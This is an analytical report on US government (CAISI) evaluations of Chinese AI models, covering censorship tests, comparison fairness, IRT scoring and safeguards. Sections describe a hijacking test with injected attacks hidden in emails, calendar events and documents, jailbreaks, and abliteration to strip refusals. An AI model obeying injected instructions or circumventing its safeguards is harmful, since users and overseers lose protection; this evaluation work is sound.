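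The American models did not score zero either, possibly because some of the talking points are partly true or because the graders made mistakes. Training data is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported on research into how state-controlled media influence language models, which found that commercial models describe China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. A developer could therefore pass on a government's message unintentionally by training on text that the government had shaped.

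CAISI ran the weights itself, so the political slant it found must be in the model rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's servers. It is less clear whether the slant survives when other developers build on the model. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the party's guidance of opinion. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT examined a model distilled from a Chinese one, meaning trained on its outputs, and found that the censorship had not carried over. CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why. Both findings may be right, because modifying a model's weights is different from training another model on its answers.

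### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI ran the test again in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released that month. It added Spanish and Arabic, and compared Kimi with GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, R1 and R1-0528. Kimi aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. CAISI called the model "highly censored" in Chinese, at a rate similar to R1-0528's, and "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages.

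CAISI had expanded both the set of questions and the set of narrative flags since September, and warned that scores from the two reports are not directly comparable. Kimi's score therefore does not necessarily mean that it was twice as censored as V3.1, which scored 12% in Chinese. For example, a model that repeats one of the ten talking points on a test scores 10%. If the evaluator adds ten more talking points and the model repeats four of them, its score rises to 25%, although the model has not changed.

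The comparison between Kimi and R1-0528 is still valid because CAISI used the expanded set for both. The gap between Kimi's answers in Chinese and in English also holds. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found a similar effect when it asked Kimi and DeepSeek about politics, human rights and foreign affairs in many countries. The share of answers with significant CCP framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in another language.

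CEIAS also found the party's messaging in answers about other countries, which CAISI's questions about China could miss. Kimi switched to that messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. Some models stopped discussing that country and recited China's official positions instead. An English-speaking user might see more party messaging than Kimi's 7% suggests, particularly when asking about human rights or ethnic minorities elsewhere.

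CAISI reported no test for political narratives in its 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It tested V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The assessments therefore do not show whether the increase in censorship that US officials described in July 2025 has continued.

### Refusals, errors and contested views

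Refusals are the easiest to count, because a grader does not have to know who is right about Taiwan to see that a model has declined to discuss it. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster measured how often R1 refused to answer prompts on topics such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. The prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

Graders need to know the facts to identify factual errors. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) found that responses from Chinese models included the claim that there is "no such thing as a 'Taiwanese President'". This is false, whatever one thinks of the office's legal standing, because Taiwan elects a president.

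The same audit, by a company that rates the reliability of news, also counted "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim. Governments disagree about Taiwan's status, so a grader who marks the sentence true or false takes a side. The best answer would explain the disagreement. A model that gives only Beijing's position deserves criticism for leaving out the others, but this is a different fault from denying that Taiwan has an elected president.

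An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that when Estonian researchers asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, the model vaguely acknowledged international concerns and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". The answer included little about the killings, though it was not a refusal and contained no clearly false statement.

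According to the China Media Project (2025), Chinese propaganda officials suppressed talk of a "man-made disaster" after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, in which thousands of children died in badly built schools. They also promoted a story of national solidarity in the face of an unavoidable natural event. A test that counts only a model's refusals would miss answers that repeat this story.

CAISI's two descriptions of its test differ on whether a narrative must be false or misleading to count. The DeepSeek release refers to "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, which would exclude a talking point that is true and fairly presented. The Kimi report refers only to "talking points", and some of those are accurate. For example, the Chinese Communist Party often claims, largely correctly, that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. If the list includes claims like this,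 an accurate answer can raise a model's score.

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton measured refusals and inaccuracies separately in a *PNAS Nexus* study. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) reports that they put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the American models. CEIAS's summary of the study gives refusal rates of 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the American models.

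The gap in refusals was at least tenfold, while DeepSeek's rate of inaccuracy was a little over twice the highest American rate. If CAISI's questions produced a similar pattern, a score based on repeated talking points would leave out the largest difference between the two groups, and CAISI may have understated the censorship in DeepSeek's models.

### The missing American narratives

CAISI asked American and DeepSeek models the same questions about China, but it did not test whether any of them repeated false claims by the American government. This was among Hartford's complaints. A model could score 0% on CAISI's test and still repeat, for example, the American government's 2003 claim that Iraq had stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

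One reply is that an answer from V3.1 denying that Taiwan has a president would be false whatever errors GPT-5 makes about Iraq. This is a good defence of the individual findings, because a company that needs reliable answers about China can use CAISI's results without knowing how the models answer questions about American history.

The comparison between countries is harder to defend. All the questions concerned China, where Chinese developers are probably under the most pressure, and none concerned the subjects on which American models are most likely to favour Washington. The results therefore show that DeepSeek's models repeat more of Beijing's claims than American models do, but not that American models are less biased towards their own government.

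Defenders of the test can also point to Chinese law. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2023 the Chinese government directed companies to teach their models to stick to "core socialist values". *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, says the law obliges developers to build the party's censorship into their models. China has publicly stated that it regulates AI outputs to uphold those values. American developers have no comparable general duty to promote their government's views.

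Chinese developers also test their own models for political knowledge. The China Media Project (2025) examined C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese-language benchmarks whose questions include what a model should know to discuss China's political system "correctly". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent all claimed overall scores in the 80s or 90s. An answer that earns a point on one of these benchmarks could count against the model on CAISI's. C-Eval's creators complain that English-language benchmarks are biased towards the domestic knowledge of the regions that produce them.

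The legal difference is a good reason to look for state influence in Chinese models first. But it does not show how much state influence there is in American models, where it could come from training data or a developer's own caution. In a test described by Fortune, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, found that American models sometimes behaved as if authoritarian countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere. No American law required this behavior, which the board called "censorship-by-proxy".

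CAISI's result is therefore sound evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat party claims, especially in Chinese, but it is an incomplete measure of which country's models are more politically biased.

### What a symmetrical test would look like

A symmetrical test would use two lists of false claims, one from Chinese officials and one from American officials. Researchers would choose both lists by the same rule, such as taking an equal number of claims from each government that fact-checkers in several other countries had judged false. Every model would answer questions about both lists in the same languages. CAISI has filled in half of the resulting table, in which the figure for Chinese models is DeepSeek V3.1's result in Chinese.

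| | False or misleading Chinese official claims | False or misleading American official claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 12% | Not tested |
| American models | 2–3% | Not tested |

If American models repeated 12% of the American claims and Chinese models repeated 2–3% of them, both countries' models would be equally biased towards their own governments. If American models also repeated only 2–3%, the bias would be mainly in the Chinese models. The existing results are compatible with either outcome.

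Grading the answers would need as much care as writing the questions. Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, although official phrases may give it away. They should come from several countries, and the researchers should publish how often the graders agreed. The researchers would score refusals, factual errors and one-sided accounts of contested issues separately. A reader who disagreed with how answers about Taiwan were graded could then ignore the score for one-sidedness and still use the other two.

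Several studies have tried parts of this design. The Oversight Board gave identical political prompts to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The prompts were about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Covering five countries reduces the focus on a single government, but the United States was not among them, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer. Meta's own board was also testing Meta's models.

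Another approach is to ask about a third country's propaganda. In an audit reported by CEPA, Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. DeepSeek answered mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but the audit shows that a model's answers can shift towards the official line of a country other than its developer's.

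*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint, compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high using 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, based on Chinese-language news. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that a model could not simply recognise a forbidden topic. GPT-4o scored the answers, and people also annotated some of them. Automated scoring makes a large test affordable, but here one OpenAI model was grading another against a Chinese competitor. The study also measures hostility to the United States but not excessive favour towards it, so a model biased in favour of the United States could score very well.

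Evaluators can also test how models would act, which avoids official narratives. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave American, European and Chinese models the same foreign-policy questions, including more than 400 crisis scenarios based on an academic dataset of disputes between states. DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of other models that earlier tests had found prone to escalation. Because every model faced the same choices, the researchers did not have to decide which government's account of history was true. But a tendency to escalate is not the same as loyalty to a government, so this method can supplement a test of political narratives but not replace it.

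## What makes a comparison between rival models fair

CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions about Chinese politics but none about American politics, which made the comparison lopsided. Tests of ability can be lopsided in less visible ways, because the evaluator chooses the benchmarks, the models used for comparison, the settings, the budget for each task and which safeguards stay on. Any of these choices can widen or narrow the gap between models.

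A comparison between rival models is fair if each choice about how to test them follows from the question the evaluator wants to answer, and if the evaluator would have made the same choice had the models swapped countries. Treating the models identically does not guarantee fairness, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. Readers may still take a fair comparison to answer a question that it does not.

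### Choices that can tilt the result

The closest thing to an international standard is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The guide builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that CAISI released for comment in January 2026, so it is reasonable to hold CAISI to the guide.

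The network recommends that evaluators always score outputs with the same criteria and graders. It allows more freedom in how they obtain the outputs. If the aim is to measure what a model can do at its best, each model should get the prompts and settings that suit it.

A model's settings can greatly change its score. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for V4 Pro at several levels of "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model reasons before answering. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 31.7% with reasoning switched off and 95.2% at maximum effort. An evaluator could therefore create a large gap by switching reasoning off for only one side. CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum effort and the American models at "max" or "xhigh".

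A fair comparison also depends on how prompts are worded. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that small changes to prompts systematically bias measured performance, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Budgets are harder to set fairly. In its tests of agents, CAISI counts each token a model writes as 1 and each new token it reads as 0.23, then adds 0.02 for every token it reads, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones might read 5 million in total, because it rereads its history at every step. It would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 100,000 = 392,000 weighted tokens, which is within the limit of 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. If it wrote twice as much, it would need 592,000 and run out.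 The rule is the same for every model, but it favours models that write briefly. That is sensible for measuring what a model can do within a given token budget, but less so for measuring what it can do at all.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a "semi-private" version that a few outside parties may have seen. The results below are in per cent, except for the last row.

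| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
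| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests), but by margins small enough to be due to chance. It was far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator could have reported near parity with Opus 4.6 by testing only science and mathematics, or could have left those subjects out and reported a much larger gap than CAISI did.

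CAISI dealt with this risk by committing to its suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. The International Network recommends a fuller version, called preregistration, in which evaluators also approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. Neither practice stops an evaluator from choosing tests on which it expects its own country's models to do well. CAISI built PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and OpenAI developed FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified. If a Chinese agency compared GPT-5.5 with V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek had written, American readers would want to know whether DeepSeek had trained its models for them. OpenAI's tests show little sign of favoring its own models here, since V4 Pro did as well as GPT-5.4 mini on both.

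Evaluators also choose how to weight the benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks in abstract reasoning, so it counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably have helped V4 Pro. But there is a good argument for CAISI's choice, because the models scored so close to 100% on the mathematics tests that those tests could hardly separate them.

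V4 Pro may have seen some public tests in training, but the scores in the table are not good evidence of it. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and only 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini fell by about as much, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder for models of this strength. That would also fit the smaller drops for stronger models, which were 19 points for Opus 4.6 and three for GPT-5.5.

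### How CAISI turns results into one score

The last row of the table comes from item response theory (IRT). Exam boards developed the method for tests in which students answer questions of unknown difficulty, and CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

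p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, θ − δ = 0 and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it uses a computer to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks.

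Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds. The ratio depends only on the difference in ability, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds, as in chess Elo ratings.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. Since 460 / 400 = 1.15, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18, and the 93% success rate becomes a range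 of 92–95%.

These figures are larger than the raw scores suggest because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, including some that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's 78% and V4 Pro's 44% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. If V4 Pro solved three tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, its average would be 50%. With odds 14 times as high, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time. Its average would be 69%, which seems a modest lead even though the difference in ability is the full 460 points.

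IRT also helps with comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, describing a similar index, explains that the method can compare students who sat different exams. In the same way, CAISI can place an older model on its chart for V4 Pro, which covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, even if nobody has run that model on every newer test.

### Weaknesses of the single score

The 1PL model assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) notes that more complex versions also estimate how well each task separates strong models from weak ones, and whether the task can be solved at all. Under 1PL, a task that is impossible because its answer key is wrong just looks very hard. CAISI chose the simple version because it predicted results well.

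The number of models may be a more serious weakness. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions, based on six well-known benchmarks. Methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. CAISI used only 35 models, while the 1PL analyses in *Every Eval Ever* use between 46 and 69 for each benchmark. But GPT-5.5 did at least as well as V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks, so their order is not in doubt. The size of the gap is uncertain, and CAISI's margins of error may be too narrow if the statistical model does not fit the data.

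V4 Pro's hacking score, which made up a fifth of the overall score, is a special case. CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate the score on the whole set. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises that methods for filling gaps in such data should account for why the data are missing. If CAISI left out challenges at random, the estimate should be close. If it left out the slow or difficult ones, the estimate depends on the same challenges being hard for V4 Pro as for the other models. CAISI marked the score as an estimate but did not explain how it chose the sample.

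A single scale also hides differences between abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures four abilities instead of one, partly because scores seem to vary along more than one dimension even among AI models. V4 Pro's results fit that view. Its overall score is 199 points below Opus 4.6's, which implies that Opus 4.6 should do better on every task, but V4 Pro did slightly better in mathematics. For someone who needs a model for mathematics, the mathematics tests are more useful than the overall score.

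### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI matched V4 Pro's score with that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag was about eight months. The lag is not a forecast of how long DeepSeek will need to reach GPT-5.5's level, because that depends on how fast the company improves from now on.

CAISI also draws a trend line for each country and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines, which makes the result less dependent on a single pair of models. For the GLM-5.2 report, it fitted the lines only to "frontier" models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It started with OpenAI's o1 because that was when frontier models began to support reasoning.

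Using straight lines assumes that ability rises by the same number of points each month, but the American scores in the V4 Pro assessment appear to have risen faster over time. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the score rose by about 200 points, or 33 a month. It then rose by another 261 points to GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by the end of April. The average from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was therefore more than 50 points a month.

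The faster scores rise, the less an error in a Chinese model's score changes its estimated lag. A 100-point error would shift the lag by three months if scores rise 33 points a month, and by two months if they rise 50. The stated 28-point margin of error for V4 Pro amounts to less than a month at either pace. A different choice of benchmarks could easily have a larger effect.

The Chinese line includes only models CAISI has tested, so if CAISI misses a strong Chinese model, the lag will look longer than it is. CAISI was careful to describe V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated to date.

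CAISI's reports put V4 Pro's lag at eight months and GLM-5.2's at six, but CAISI changed the test suite between the two. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. CAISI may have had good reasons for the change, such as wanting to measure advanced hacking, but the second report contains no statement that the new suite was fixed in advance. Part of the two-month difference could therefore be due to the change in tests rather than to China catching up.

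### DeepSeek's own comparison

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4 Pro with the American models Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 Pro scored highest of the four on two competitive programming tests, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 67.9%, behind GPT-5.4 at 75.1%.

CAISI concluded from this data that V4 Pro would be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, and contrasted this with its own estimate of an eight-month lag. But DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that its development trailed the frontier by about three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treated that estimate as a concession. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also quoted it and said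 the gap felt larger. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates therefore differ by two to five months, rather than the six that CAISI's presentation suggests.

Some of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's results comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek included Chinese-SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 84.4% to 76.4%. CAISI included no such test, and DeepSeek reported no result on ARC-AGI-2. Both choices are defensible, since many of DeepSeek's customers write in Chinese and few of CAISI's readers do. CAISI had the better procedure, because it committed to its tests beforehand and withheld some of them from developers.

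The rest comes from how each side ran the tests. The table compares the two benchmarks that appear in both reports.

| Benchmark | Model | DeepSeek's report | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | V4 Pro | 90.1% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |

The reports agree on GPQA, where the model only has to answer a question. On SWE-Bench Verified, where it works as an agent, V4 Pro lost almost seven points under CAISI's conditions and Opus 4.6 lost about two. DeepSeek ran its model in its own agent framework, with up to 500 steps. CAISI ran every model in the same standard agent, with the same token budget, and noted that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Chance may explain part of the difference, since V4 Pro's score had a standard error of 2.8 points.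 V4 Pro may also work best in the framework DeepSeek built for it, or it may have run out of tokens more often.

CAISI checked its set-up with GPQA, which does not involve an agent, so the check could not have revealed this problem. CAISI's figure is the better guide for a buyer who plans to use a standard agent, but DeepSeek's may be closer to the most that V4 Pro can do.

### A cost comparison that favoured DeepSeek

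V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

CAISI chose the reference model by removing American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are well matched in ability, as their overall scores of 749 and 800 are within the margins of error. The filter also made the cost comparison harder for V4 Pro, because it excluded the most expensive American models.

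The price filter is questionable, though, because a high price per token does not always mean a high cost per task. The filter may have led CAISI to exclude an American model that would have beaten both. Comparing V4 Pro with every American model of similar ability would have been fairer.

The two models' prices also have different structures. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, against $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini, but its output was 23% cheaper, and input that the service had already stored cost about a fifth as much. V4 Pro is therefore relatively cheap for agents that reread the same material many times, and relatively expensive for reading a long document once and writing a short answer.

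CAISI calculated costs only from tasks that both models solved. This avoids rewarding a model for stopping early, but it leaves out what customers spend on failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. Those were the two held-out benchmarks, so the cost finding depends entirely on public ones.

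### GLM-5.2: ability and resistance to hijacking

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the claims of the developer, Z.ai, with its own results. Z.ai had called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Z.ai had also placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

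In other subjects, GLM-5.2 was close to the best. It scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, while Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and 90.9%. The American lead was clearest in software engineering and hacking. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

CAISI made several choices that improved the model's performance, or at least avoided reducing it. It used Z.ai's mathematics prompt and recommended settings. It ran a compressed version of the weights, called FP8, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. The International Network warns that evaluators who host a model themselves may accidentally degrade it, and recommends comparing some results with the developer's, which CAISI did.

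Even so, the scores are less exact than they look. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. The difference is too small to change any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it is almost three times the standard error, so the set-up probably differed.

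The hijacking test, in which no public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, was demanding. CAISI collected 31 public attacks and used them to try to make each model carry out four harmful tasks. For each model, task and hiding place (an email, a calendar event or a document), it found the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured how well that attack worked on another.

A developer can train a model against attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one harmful task and one hiding place, with five runs.

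The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model builds a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would have counted against a model as much as a dangerous one.

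### Safeguards on or off

CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards when measuring ability and turned them on when measuring security and resistance to misuse. With the safeguards on, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus ran as the public gets them, including any filters for particular subjects. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights and added no filters.

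Each part of the report therefore shows the American models in their more flattering form. They score highest for ability with their filters off and refuse the most requests with their filters on, but an ordinary customer cannot get both at once. In the public version of GPT-5.5, a filter may interrupt an ExploitBench task, on which the unfiltered version scored 40.7% in CAISI's test. The Chinese models' scores all come from one configuration, which anyone can download.

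There are good arguments for testing this way. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards are on and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test, and CAISI did both. Filters on American models would obscure a comparison meant to show how far China's technology has come. If the purpose is to find out what protection users get, the evaluator should test what users actually run. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations which run the model themselves have to provide their own access controls, monitoring and enforcement of rules. A company that downloads the weights gets no filter with them, so if CAISI had added one, it would have been testing a product it had made itself.

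CAISI compared complete American products with a component of a Chinese one. Z.ai also offers GLM-5.2 as an online service, which may have filters, but CAISI did not test it. Comparing GPT-5.5 with filters to GLM-5.2 without them is the wrong comparison for the many customers who use such services because they lack the hardware to run a large model.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of openness, because every American model in the safeguard tests was closed and every Chinese one was open-weight. CAISI would presumably have tested an American open-weight model without filters too, so its rule would be the same if the countries were swapped. But it included no such model. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer biology questions than the American models, but their filters may account for the whole difference, so the finding does not show that Z.ai trained its model less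 carefully. CAISI could have used gpt-oss as a control, as it had included that model in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

The fairest set-up depends on the question, as the table shows.

| Question | American models | Chinese models | Did CAISI test this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What protection does a buyer get from an American service, compared with a Chinese model run in-house? | Filters on | No filters added | Yes |
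| Which company's online service resists misuse better? | Filters on | The developer's own service | American side only |
| Which developer trained its model better to refuse? | Filters off | No filters added | Chinese side only |
| How much could a skilled attacker do with each model? | Filters off and trained refusals removed | Trained refusals removed | In part |

CAISI's set-up is fair for answering the first question, a practical one for American companies. It is not suited to answering the second or third, although a headline about "Chinese AI safeguards" would suggest an answer to both.

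GLM-5.2's success in the hijacking test is more impressive because it resisted all the public attacks with only the protections Z.ai had trained into it, while the American models had their system-level protections on. A company that added its own filter to GLM-5.2 might get even better results.

For the last question, CAISI's results give only a lower limit. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place throughout, even when it measured ability. People with the weights can remove these refusals by altering the weights, a technique called abliteration. A government worried about a hostile group running GLM-5.2 on its own computers should therefore care little about how often the model refuses, and much more about the attacks the model built on ExploitBench.

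## Whether outsiders can check the results

CAISI chose the benchmarks for its assessments, ran them and calculated the scores. An outsider who doubts a score can repeat the test with the same model, tasks and settings, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's scores. If the new score matches, the original tester ran the test as described and calculated the score correctly. The test may still be flawed, because a wrong answer key produces the same wrong score every time.

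Researchers can also check the finding with their own tests. If they too find that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, the finding probably doesn't depend on a quirk in CAISI's tasks. A different result is harder to interpret, since the two groups may have measured different things.

In joint testing, two bodies evaluate a model together and publish a single result. Each can catch the other's mistakes, and neither can easily alter the findings alone. But both may miss the same problems, and readers see only what the two agreed to publish.

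### What an outsider can rerun

An outsider could repeat most of the ability tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2. CAISI published the settings and token budgets, and named the version of the weights it used. Eight of the nine ability benchmarks are public, including four that CAISI developed. It ran the agent tests with Inspect, open-source testing software from UK AISI.

| Material | Can an outsider rerun it? | What the outsider lacks |
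|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's weights | Yes | Nothing, given enough data-centre chips |
| Eight public ability benchmarks | Yes | Nothing |
| Inspect and its standard agent | Yes | Nothing |
| PortBench | No | The tasks |
| HijackEval, the hijacking test | No | The simulated office and the attacks that CAISI's automated system found |
| Safeguard tests | No | The 30 hacking requests and the biology questions |
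| American models with filters off | No | Special access from the developers |
| Overall ability score | In part | Task-by-task results for all 35 models |

Nearly all of the findings on security and safeguards depend on private material. These findings matter most to a company deciding whether a Chinese model is safe to use, but it has to take them on trust. The exception is the finding that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks.

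The American models' scores are also hard to check. Someone who got a lower ExploitBench score from the public version of GPT-5.5 could not tell whether CAISI had made a mistake or OpenAI's filters were responsible. Developers can change or withdraw a closed model, while copies of open weights remain available. In a few years, outsiders may still be able to check GLM-5.2's score but not the gap between it and GPT-5.5's.

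### Why held-out tests require trust

Developers cannot train a model on tasks they have never seen, and this seems to affect benchmark results. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

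The team suspects that developers of open models either fail to remove benchmark tasks from their training data or train their models to do well on the tests. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* likewise compares benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. But part of the difference may come from how the models are hosted. To keep private tasks away from Chinese developers, evaluators often run the models through other hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly degraded version. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by hosting the model itself.

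Keeping a test secret also makes it harder for critics to find faults in it. CAISI relied on PortBench when it disputed how Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 against Anthropic's models. Z.ai cannot inspect the tasks, so it cannot show that any are faulty or happen to suit American models. Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks concerned the 2025 report, but it applies equally here.

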